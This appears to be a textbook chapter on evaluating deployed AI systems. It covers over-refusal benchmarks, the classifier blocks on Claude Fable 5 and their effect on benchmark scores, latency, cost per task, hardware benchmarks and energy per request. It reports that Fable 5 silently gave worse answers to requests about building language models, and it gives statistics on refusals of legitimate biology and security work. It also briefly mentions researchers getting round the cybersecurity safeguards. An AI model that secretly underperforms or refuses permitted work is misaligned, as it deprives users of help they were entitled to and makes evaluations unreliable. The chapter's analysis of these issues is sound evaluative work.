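The early tests for wrongful refusals used harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 harmful prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench (2024) by using language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, which produced about 80,000 prompts.

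Anthropic's current test follows the same approach with its own prompts. They are sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, and they cover the same policy areas and languages as its harmful requests. In the September system card, Anthropic reports these rates of wrongful refusal:

| Model | API, no added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
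| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions on claude.ai make every model refuse more harmless requests by mistake. For Fable 5.1, they also cut the failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. In a realistic mix of 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 1,000 of them harmful, the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause about 340 wrongful refusals, or about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful reply prevented. Most people would probably still accept that.

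The larger problem is that these rates, like Anthropic's harmless response rates, measure only how often the model itself declines and leave out the production classifiers. By that measure, Fable 5 wrongly refused one harmless request in 10,000 on the API, so a buyer who read only the over-refusal table would have expected almost no trouble. But *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that when one of the newsletter's reporters asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch, the safeguards moved the conversation to a weaker model.

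Tests that use samples of real traffic can cover the classifiers that block requests. To see how often these classifiers interrupt legitimate security work, Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to an attack. It then measured how many of these sessions each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

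This is closer to what customers experience than a set of invented prompts, though it still depends on how the grader defines defensive work. The sample also excludes people who had already stopped using Claude for security tasks. If safeguards interrupted those people most, the measured block rate would be too low.

Whether a block counts as wrongful also depends on the definition. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier blocks something it isn't intended to block. A virologist working on a vaccine may be harmless, but Anthropic intends to block most requests about virology because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon, so it wouldn't count blocking such a request as a false positive. Under the definition used here, blocking the harmless virologist is a wrongful refusal. A developer could therefore eliminate false positives as Anthropic defines them and still block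 the virologist's requests.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, differ only in their safeguards, as do the later 5.2 pair. Mythos went to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers, and Fable to everyone. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Fable's place, and Anthropic's apps told users when this happened.

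For the time being, Anthropic blocked most biology and chemistry requests and sent them to Opus instead. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough. Mythos 5 had done better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

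Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so the share of sessions with a wrongful fallback must be lower. But an average over all sessions doesn't show which users get the fallbacks. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the overall rate would still be below 5%, and a biologist would hardly ever reach the model they had chosen.

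According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards just by using standard cancer terminology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad, though he thought Fable "obviously" the best model. A rate that is low across all users can be very high for an immunologist, so these reports are consistent with the 5% figure, although IlSoftware.it presents them as contradicting it.

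The angriest reaction was to a restriction that users couldn't see. According to the system card, Fable would give a less effective answer, without telling the user, when a request appeared aimed at developing advanced language models. A count of fallbacks would have missed these cases because no other model took over. Understanding AI reports that critics expected the measure to hinder academic research and make tests of the model unreliable. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the cause was a weak model or the safeguard.

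Anthropic relented the next evening and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It apologised in a statement to WIRED, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

### From suspension to Fable 5.2

Three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. It restored Fable on 1 July with an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

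Anthropic next improved its handling of biology questions, announcing a retrained classifier on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reached Fable, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

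Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Each of these steps came with a percentage, and the percentages have different bases:

| Step | Reported fall | What fell, and compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Biology update, August | About 85% | Biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests across its products, compared with the classifier at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
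| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% | All blocks in early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, compared with Fable 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2, cybersecurity only | About 60% | Cybersecurity blocks in the same testing |
| Fable 5.2, biology only | About 40% | Biology blocks in the same testing |

The August figure changed meaning within a month. It first described all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then reported that the classifiers fire 85% less often for *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported this as 85% fewer interventions for medical or biology questions. A pharmacologist reading the Axios version might expect far more help with drug development than any of these updates provided.

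The September figure reflects two changes. Anthropic says that the classifiers had become more precise and that Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, which Fable 5 was not. The system card limits this permission to source code. Searching compiled programs remained blocked because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. Both changes help security staff, but permitting requests that were previously forbidden does not make the classifiers more accurate.

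Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by 55% overall with Fable 5.2, with cybersecurity blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40%. If few blocks belonged to other categories, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Combining the two cybersecurity reductions in the table gives a total reduction of about 84% since Fable 5, but this is only a rough estimate because the first figure covers Claude Code alone and the second covers three products.

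Le Goff notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that none of these percentages is a user's chance of being blocked. If 4% of sessions had a block under Fable 5.1, a 55% fall would leave 1.8%, and if 0.4% had one, it would leave 0.18%. Le Goff also mentions an independent test in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure still fell back to Opus 4.8. One case can't establish a rate, but the request was the sort of defensive work that the updates were supposed to let through.

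A system can block fewer requests by letting more harmful ones through, so missed harm needs checking too. The evidence on this is fairly good for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that its classifiers got the maximum score on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, although a test with a maximum score can't reveal small losses. It also reports that Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker allowed 400 calls to the model. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security repeats Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before.

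### How blocks disturb quality scores

Independent testers of Fable 5 had to decide how to handle questions the model refused to answer. They could count the fallback model's answer, count the refusal as a failure, or leave the question out. The choice greatly affected the results in some subjects but made little difference in others.

Artificial Analysis included fallback answers in Fable 5's score. About 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came first with a blended score of 64.9. That score is a reasonable estimate of what someone would get from Anthropic's apps, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone because it includes a good deal of Opus 4.8's work.

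Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published scores both ways:

| Vals AI result for Fable 5 | Opus answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Opus answered correctly in Fable's place, so the safeguards must have intervened on at least that much of the test. The overall index barely moved, presumably because few of its tasks involved the blocked subjects. A chemistry company that looked only at the index would have learned almost nothing about how Fable would handle its requests.

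On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, in some cases switching to Opus partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over.

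The combined score was 22.0%, but with 35% of tasks diverted, the two pass rates would average about 21.0%. The evaluators may have used slightly different sets of tasks for the different figures. The safeguards diverted science questions in particular, so the 22.8%, which leaves out the diverted tasks, is Fable 5's score on a test with less science in it.

Developers must also choose whether to leave safeguards on when they test their own models. Anthropic left the production safeguards on when it compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, and warned that this probably lowered both models' scores. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. But Fable 5 got a zero on any task the safeguards blocked, while blocked Fable 5.1 tasks went to an Opus model that could still complete them. This difference may account for some of the gain.

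A cleaner comparison is between two versions of the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Apart from chance, the stricter safeguards account for the gap of about five points. Outsiders couldn't make this comparison for Fable 5, because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public.

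For someone choosing a model, the right score is the one that counts fallback answers if their product will use fallback, and otherwise the one that counts refusals as failures. Either score can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

### Whether to launch with broad blocks

Anthropic says the alternative to launching Fable 5 with broad blocks was to delay the model by weeks or months while waiting for a more precise biology classifier. This estimate seems fair, since the improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, though the suspension took up almost three weeks of that time. Meanwhile, people outside the restricted fields could use the model. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, because they would have had to use Opus 4.8 either way.

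Wrongly blocking a request is also easier to correct than wrongly allowing one. A student whose question about proteins goes to Opus can ask again after the next update, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop one, and legitimate research often resembles the dangerous kind. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If a classifier can't yet tell the two kinds of research apart, blocking is the better choice under the formula above, even when the probability of harm is tiny.

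The comparison with a delay stops being persuasive once the delay would have ended. In November, five months after the launch, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks. By then broad blocking was a standing policy, and it hindered vaccine researchers, drug developers and security testers, whose work supplies many of the benefits that Anthropic cites as reasons for releasing the model. Access programmes for vetted professionals are meant to fix this, but they have been slow. In June Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. By 1 September it had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of organisations in the United States.

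Broad blocks also protect the public only to the extent that attackers lack alternatives. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. By the company's own account, then, the extra classifier prevented very little harm while interrupting ordinary programmers. It also helped bring the model back, which may have been enough to justify it. The case for blocking is much stronger where Fable can do something that no freely available model can, as Anthropic believes it can in parts of biology.

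Refusing harmless requests also hurts Anthropic's business. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This gives Anthropic an incentive to remove needless blocks, and possibly some needed ones. Customers complain about a wrongful refusal within hours, while a missed attack may go unnoticed for months and hurt people who have never used the product. A developer that announces fewer blocks should therefore also publish how many harmful test requests still get through.

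## Response time and cost per task

An answer can be correct and harmless and still arrive too late or cost too much. Whether the refund assistant meets its limits of 4 seconds and €0.40 depends on when the engineers start and stop timing, how busy the hardware is, and what happens after a failed attempt.

### From the first token to the last

A language model reads the whole request before it writes its answer one token at a time, and engineers time the two phases separately. *Time to first token* runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer. It includes any wait in a queue, and it grows with the length of the request. *Time per output token* is the average gap between the tokens after that. *End-to-end latency* is the time until the answer is complete. For an answer of n tokens,

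end-to-end latency = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

If the first token takes 0.5 seconds and each later one takes 0.02 seconds, a 300-token answer takes about 6.5 seconds, which exceeds the shop's limit. A customer reading the chat may not mind, because the text starts to appear after half a second and then arrives faster than most people read. But the end-to-end time matters for refunds, because the payment tool needs the complete instruction before it can act.

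Time to first token is ambiguous for a model that reasons before it answers. If the model generates 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens at 50 tokens per second, the user waits an extra 20 seconds for the first visible word. Testers therefore have to state whether they measure the time to the first token of any kind or to the first token the user can read.

### Throughput, memory and utilisation

*Throughput* is the total work a system completes per second for all users, usually counted in tokens. Operators raise it by *batching*, or processing many requests at once. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and one fetch can serve every request in the batch. Larger batches therefore produce many more tokens per second in total, but each user's tokens arrive somewhat more slowly.

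Memory limits the size of the batch. Besides the weights, it has to hold a *key-value cache* for each request, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so far. The cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 0.33 megabytes per token. Long agent sessions use a great deal of this. NVIDIA (2026), describing the sessions in a new benchmark, reports that the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by response 300, in the sessions that lasted that long. For the model above, one session's cache would grow from about 10 gigabytes to 66. Memory with room for six such sessions at the start would not quite hold one at the end.

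*Hardware utilisation* is the share of a machine's capacity in use. Some operators measure the share of time a chip is busy, and others measure the share of its peak arithmetic rate it achieves. The two can differ widely, because a chip waiting for memory counts as busy but calculates little. Owners want high utilisation by either measure, since an idle chip costs almost as much to own as a busy one.

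High utilisation also lengthens queues. In the simplest model, a server handles one request at a time, requests arrive at random, and the work they need varies randomly around an average. Then

average response time = average service time / (1 − utilisation)

A request that needs 1 second of work takes 2 seconds on average at 50% utilisation, 5 seconds at 80%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%. Random arrivals come in bunches, which a server clears during the quiet moments that follow, but near full load there are hardly any quiet moments. Servers that batch requests don't match these figures exactly, but their queues also grow steeply as they approach capacity.

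### The slowest requests

If 99 requests take 1 second and one takes 30, the average is 1.29 seconds, which no user experienced. Engineers therefore also report *tail latency*, the response time that only a small share of requests exceed, such as 5% (p95) or 1% (p99). The shop's 4-second limit is a p95, so one request in 20 may take longer.

Even a p99 can sound better than it is for agents, which make many calls to finish one task. If a task makes 20 independent calls in a row, the chance that at least one belongs to the slowest 1% is

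1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If slow calls were independent, a task with 20 calls would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the slowest 5%. In practice, slow calls cluster when the server is overloaded, so fewer tasks are affected, but an affected task may hit several. Evaluators can therefore learn how long tasks take only by timing them from start to finish.

Load tests can also miss the slowest responses. If the test program waits for each reply before sending the next request, it sends fewer requests when the server is slow, whereas real customers keep arriving. A fairer test fixes the sending times in advance and includes any resulting delays in the response times.

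### How MLPerf compares hardware

A chipmaker can increase throughput by making every user wait longer, or by storing the model's numbers at a lower precision that may worsen its answers. Two throughput figures are therefore comparable only if both systems met the same standard of speed and quality. MLPerf Inference, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, sets that standard. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) explains that each test fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target. The results to compare are those in the "closed" division, where submitters must use the same model as the reference version.

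In the tests' offline scenario, all the requests are available at the start and only throughput counts. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the submitter raises their rate for as long as the system keeps its slowest responses within set latency limits. Interactive scenarios have tighter limits. For the model Llama 2 70B, for example, the server limits were 2 seconds to the first token and 0.2 seconds per token after that, while the interactive limits were 0.45 and 0.04 seconds.

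In results from April 2026, NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, which has latency limits. StorageReview attributes both figures to the same 288-chip system, so meeting those limits reduced throughput by 38%. NVIDIA's interactive figure was only 250,634, but its table combines seven entries, and some of that drop may come from a smaller system.

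MLCommons published its newest round of test results, version 6.1, on 16 September 2026, with submissions from a record 30 organisations. One new test times a chain of models that finds passages in a collection of documents and writes an answer from them. Another runs a coding agent on a small local machine. Two interactive tests now allow *speculative decoding*, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass.

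According to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), the best server result per chip for DeepSeek-R1 was 5.7 times as high as a year earlier. MLCommons credits new chips, better software and lower numerical precision. Results at lower precision counted only if the answers still met the accuracy target.

The round also included a preview of NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin. NVIDIA puts its throughput at up to 2.5 times that of the current GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 and up to 3.7 times on a model that processes images. But Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that the new chip draws 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the old one, so its throughput per watt is between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of the GB300.

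A newer benchmark from MLCommons gives a very different ratio. MLPerf Endpoints, whose first results came out on 9 November, tests systems through an API on coding and office tasks done by agents. NVIDIA compares the two systems running the model Kimi K3, at a speed of at least 50 tokens per second for each user. The Vera Rubin results are provisional:

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
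| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Tokens per second in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Time to first token (p90) | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |

Vera Rubin does about 11 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300. The comparison holds both systems to the same minimum output speed but doesn't control the wait for the first token, which was more than twice as long on Vera Rubin for the slowest tenth of requests. The GB300 was also running slightly above the minimum speed, so it might have been able to serve a few more users. Neither difference comes close to explaining the elevenfold gain. The models and the length of the agents' contexts probably affect the result more, so buyers should look for the test closest to their own workload.

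Even then, MLPerf Inference results aren't enough to decide what to buy. Digital Matters notes that the benchmark reports no prices, that submitters tune their software for the tests, and that a cloud service adds its own queues and rate limits. Because the chipmakers also choose which systems, models and scenarios to enter, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called the April results only partially comparable. The shop rents its model through an API, so it will have to time that API itself.

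### What a completed task costs

Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. The *cost per attempt* depends on both the *price per token* and the number of tokens the system uses. Agents use many tokens because they send the whole history of the task with every call. Providers can cache text they have already processed and charge much less for reading it again.

Forkast reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of these cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens and left the main prices at $10 for input and $50 for output. For example, an agent might start with 30,000 tokens of instructions and files and make 20 calls, each of which writes 500 tokens and adds 1,000 to the history. It would send 790,000 tokens of input in total, of which 741,000 are repeats. Ignoring any charge for storing the text, the task would cost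 $8.40 without a cache, $1.73 at the old cache price and $1.18 at the new one, so its cost with a cache fell even though the main prices did not change.

Anthropic estimates that the 75% cut in cache-read prices saves roughly 25% for typical work and up to 45% for agents with long histories. Cache reads must therefore have made up about a third of the bill in the first case and up to 60% in the second.

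An attempt can fail, so a developer also needs the *cost per successful task*, which is total spending, including failed attempts and retries, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. A system that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per success. A system that costs $0.15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $0.17 per success, so it is cheaper to use even though each attempt costs more.

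This calculation assumes that retries are independent. Suppose instead that the first system always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its success rate is still 50%, but retrying never helps. If the developer allows five attempts per task, 100 tasks cost $30 and yield 50 successes, or $0.60 per success.

It also assumes somebody notices the failures. If an employee spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $2.20 for the first system and $1.28 for the second, and the price of the model hardly matters. An automatic check is cheaper but may pass wrong answers. A check that accepts every correct answer but misses one failure in ten would leave 9% of the first system's accepted answers wrong and 1% of the second's.

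If nobody checks the results, failed tasks are not retried and the customer receives the failures. Suppose the shop's assistant can also change delivery addresses, and a wrong address costs $8 for a lost parcel. Each request then costs $0.10 plus half of $8, or $4.10, with the first system, and $0.15 plus a tenth of $8, or $0.95, with the second. The second system is better whenever an unnoticed failure costs more than 12.5 cents. A test with known answers would still put the cost per successful task at $0.20 and $0.17 because it leaves out these losses, so developers should add the expected cost of unnoticed failures separately.

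### Accuracy and cost in agent tests

For years, researchers published the accuracy of agents without their cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University objected to this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They compared published agents that wrote short programs, some with elaborate schemes for planning and self-criticism, with a simple method. This method ran a model, tried the program on the tests supplied with the problem, and ran the model again at a slightly higher temperature if the program failed. It was about as accurate as the best of the agents, and one of the elaborate agents cost more than 50 times as much.

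The example tests made this possible because they caught most failures at almost no cost. On tasks without such a check, the simple method would have no signal for when to stop, which limits how widely the result applies. The objection to publishing accuracy alone still holds, because readers of the original papers could not see how much the extra complexity cost.

The same group later built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which reports accuracy and cost together. It covered nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total. More reasoning effort nearly always costs more, but it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

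On other tasks, extra reasoning has improved results a great deal. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the chart OpenAI used to introduce its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 showed that about 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%. If cost rises in proportion to computation, the cost per correct answer went up 25-fold, from 5 times the price of a single attempt at the cheaper setting to 125 times. That can still be worth paying, because the cheaper setting may never solve the harder problems however many attempts it gets, and someone who cannot check the answers would much prefer the setting that scores 80%.

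Choosing a smaller model can save more than lowering the effort. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) lists OpenAI's statement from September that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Suppose Astra succeeds on 90% of a company's tasks and Sol on 85%, and both use the same number of tokens. If failures are easy to spot, Sol costs less than a quarter as much per success. If failures go unnoticed, Astra is worth its price when a failure costs more than 16 times as much as an Astra attempt. This favors Sol for a coding assistant with good tests, and probably Astra for an assistant that edits medical records.

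### Falling prices

Any cost figure dates quickly. Epoch AI's own estimate is in Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, which finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe the method. For each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach it at each point in time. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents. (The 75% is adjusted for guessing and corresponds to about 81% of questions right, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.)

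Prices per token have fallen far more slowly than the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's because Du tracks the price of a class of model as the models in it improve, while Epoch AI holds performance fixed and counts the tokens each model uses to reach it. A company that always buys a mid-range model will see its price per token fall at roughly Du's rate while its results improve.

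The cost of reaching a given score also falls faster when that score is new. It falls by 66% per quarter when a model first reaches the score and by 32% per quarter two years later, or roughly 75-fold and 5-fold per year. One possible reason, which Epoch AI did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. Savings may be smaller in practice, because developers may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks and most customers don't switch to the cheapest model every few months. Switching also adds testing costs, because a new model is a new configuration and the shop would have to repeat its tests for wrong refunds and leaked data.

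Bills don't necessarily shrink when a given level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so scores alone are a misleading measure of how much performance a dollar buys.

### When a late answer is dangerous

A slow response may only annoy a customer waiting for a refund, but it can cause an injury when a robot needs to brake. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines physical AI as AI systems that perceive and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The world keeps changing while such a system computes, so an action that was right for the last camera image may be wrong by the time the robot carries it out.

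The deadline follows from the physics. If a robot moves at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a, it travels

v × t + v² / (2a)

before it stops. At 1.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, braking alone takes about 0.38 metres. If a person is standing 1 metre ahead, the robot has at most 0.42 seconds to react. If the person is walking towards it at the same speed, no reaction is fast enough, and the robot has to notice them sooner or drive more slowly.

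Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives typical delays of 0.5 to 5 seconds per decision for a large language model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for small specialised models. These figures are for software decisions such as flagging spam, and they vary with the hardware. Even so, a delay of half a second would miss this deadline, however good the decision was.

Engineers have to measure a robot's response time from when its camera takes the picture. If an image waits 0.4 seconds in a queue and the model then processes it in 0.05 seconds, the model looks fast, but the robot acts on a view that is 0.45 seconds old. Engineers can avoid the queue delay by discarding old images and always processing the newest.

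When a system has to act by a deadline, a correct answer that arrives late should count as a failure. Suppose one model is right 99% of the time but on time only 90% of the time, and another is right 97% of the time and almost never late. If lateness and error are independent, the first is both correct and on time in 89% of cases and the second in about 97%. The second is therefore the better choice, although the first would score higher on an accuracy test without a time limit.

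For a robot that must meet deadlines, average response time is no use, and a 99th-percentile (p99) limit isn't strict enough. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second and is late on 1% of them misses a deadline every five seconds on average, or 5,760 times in an eight-hour shift. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one deadline in a million, testers would need about 3 million decisions without a miss, by the 3/n rule. That takes only 42 hours of driving, but late decisions cluster when the processor overheats or the network is congested, so the test has to include those conditions.

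Testing cannot rule out late answers altogether, so designers can add a simple controller, separate from the model, that stops the robot whenever the latest command is too old. A missed deadline then delays the work by a few seconds. This works well for a warehouse robot, but stopping suddenly is dangerous for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway, so the backup has to be able to land the drone or pull the car over by itself. It also makes sense to leave the robot's processor idle much of the time, so that the queue stays short when several things happen at once. Data centre operators would consider this spare capacity a waste.

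## Energy, water and carbon per request

The energy figure for a request depends on the *measurement boundary*, the list of equipment and activities that the figure covers. For example, a machine that stands idle in case demand rises still draws power, and whoever calculates the figure has to decide whether to include it. The shop's managers set a limit of 1 watt-hour (Wh) per request, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in six minutes. The same assistant could meet that limit with a narrow boundary and exceed it with a wide one.

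### Adding up the energy

Most of the energy goes to the *accelerators*, the GPUs or similar chips that run the model. The ordinary processors and memory in the same server need power too, and so do the spare machines that operators keep ready for busy periods and breakdowns. The building adds cooling and losses in power conversion. Operators express this overhead as *power usage effectiveness* (PUE):

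PUE = energy used by the whole data centre / energy used by its computing equipment

A data centre with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. The energy per request is then

(accelerators + processors and memory + idle machines) × PUE / number of requests

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this calculation for text prompts in Google's Gemini Apps. They metered the machines at their power supplies for at least a day, including those running the smaller models that classify and route prompts, and divided by the number of prompts. For the median prompt in May 2025 they found:

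| Component | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Data centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

The first three rows add up to 0.22 Wh, and Google's average PUE of 1.09 raises that to 0.24.

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by active accelerators. When Elsworth and colleagues imitated those studies, their estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh per request. Counting only active accelerators lowered it to 0.14 Wh. The remaining reduction came from using only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to mimic a benchmark on fully loaded machines.

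No single correction factor can convert accelerator energy into total energy per request, because the accelerators' share varies between servers and the overhead varies between data centres. Accelerators used about 70% of the energy in Google's active servers, but in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a server with two GPUs and two high-power processors, where the GPUs used only 55–59%. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a PUE of 1.45 as the average for US data centres. At that value, a request needs a third more energy than at Google's PUE of 1.09.

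### What the Gemini figure leaves out

Google's study covers only text prompts and excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside its data centres. No independent party has verified the data, according to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

To get their median, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few prompts with very many tokens, or sent to models running on underused machines, would distort an overall average. The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give total energy use. If 60% of prompts go to a model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and 40% go to one that uses 5 Wh,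 the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 2.1 Wh.

The Decoder objected that focusing on the low impact of one prompt draws attention away from the billions that Google serves. Google reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which it attributed to better models (23-fold) and better use of machines (1.4-fold). Some of this drop could come from moving prompts to smaller models, because the reported figure falls whenever a smaller model starts serving the median prompt.

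### Other figures for ordinary chat

Few developers have published anything comparable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what that figure covered. In February 2026 an interviewer asked him whether a query used as much energy as one and a half iPhone charges. According to The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026), he replied that it was nowhere near that much. He gave no new figure but accepted that AI's total energy use was a fair concern.

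The French developer Mistral reported its carbon emissions, water use and material use per response in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), but not its energy use. Bahi's *TokWatt* (2026), a database of 134 published estimates, showed that in October 2026 Google, OpenAI and Mistral were still the only developers that had published any per-query figures.

Company totals don't show the footprint of a single prompt. For example, Google's chief sustainability officer reported only that the company's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). California's first mandatory company emissions reports were due in November 2026, but Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that most, if not all, of the industry's existing reports don't list AI separately.

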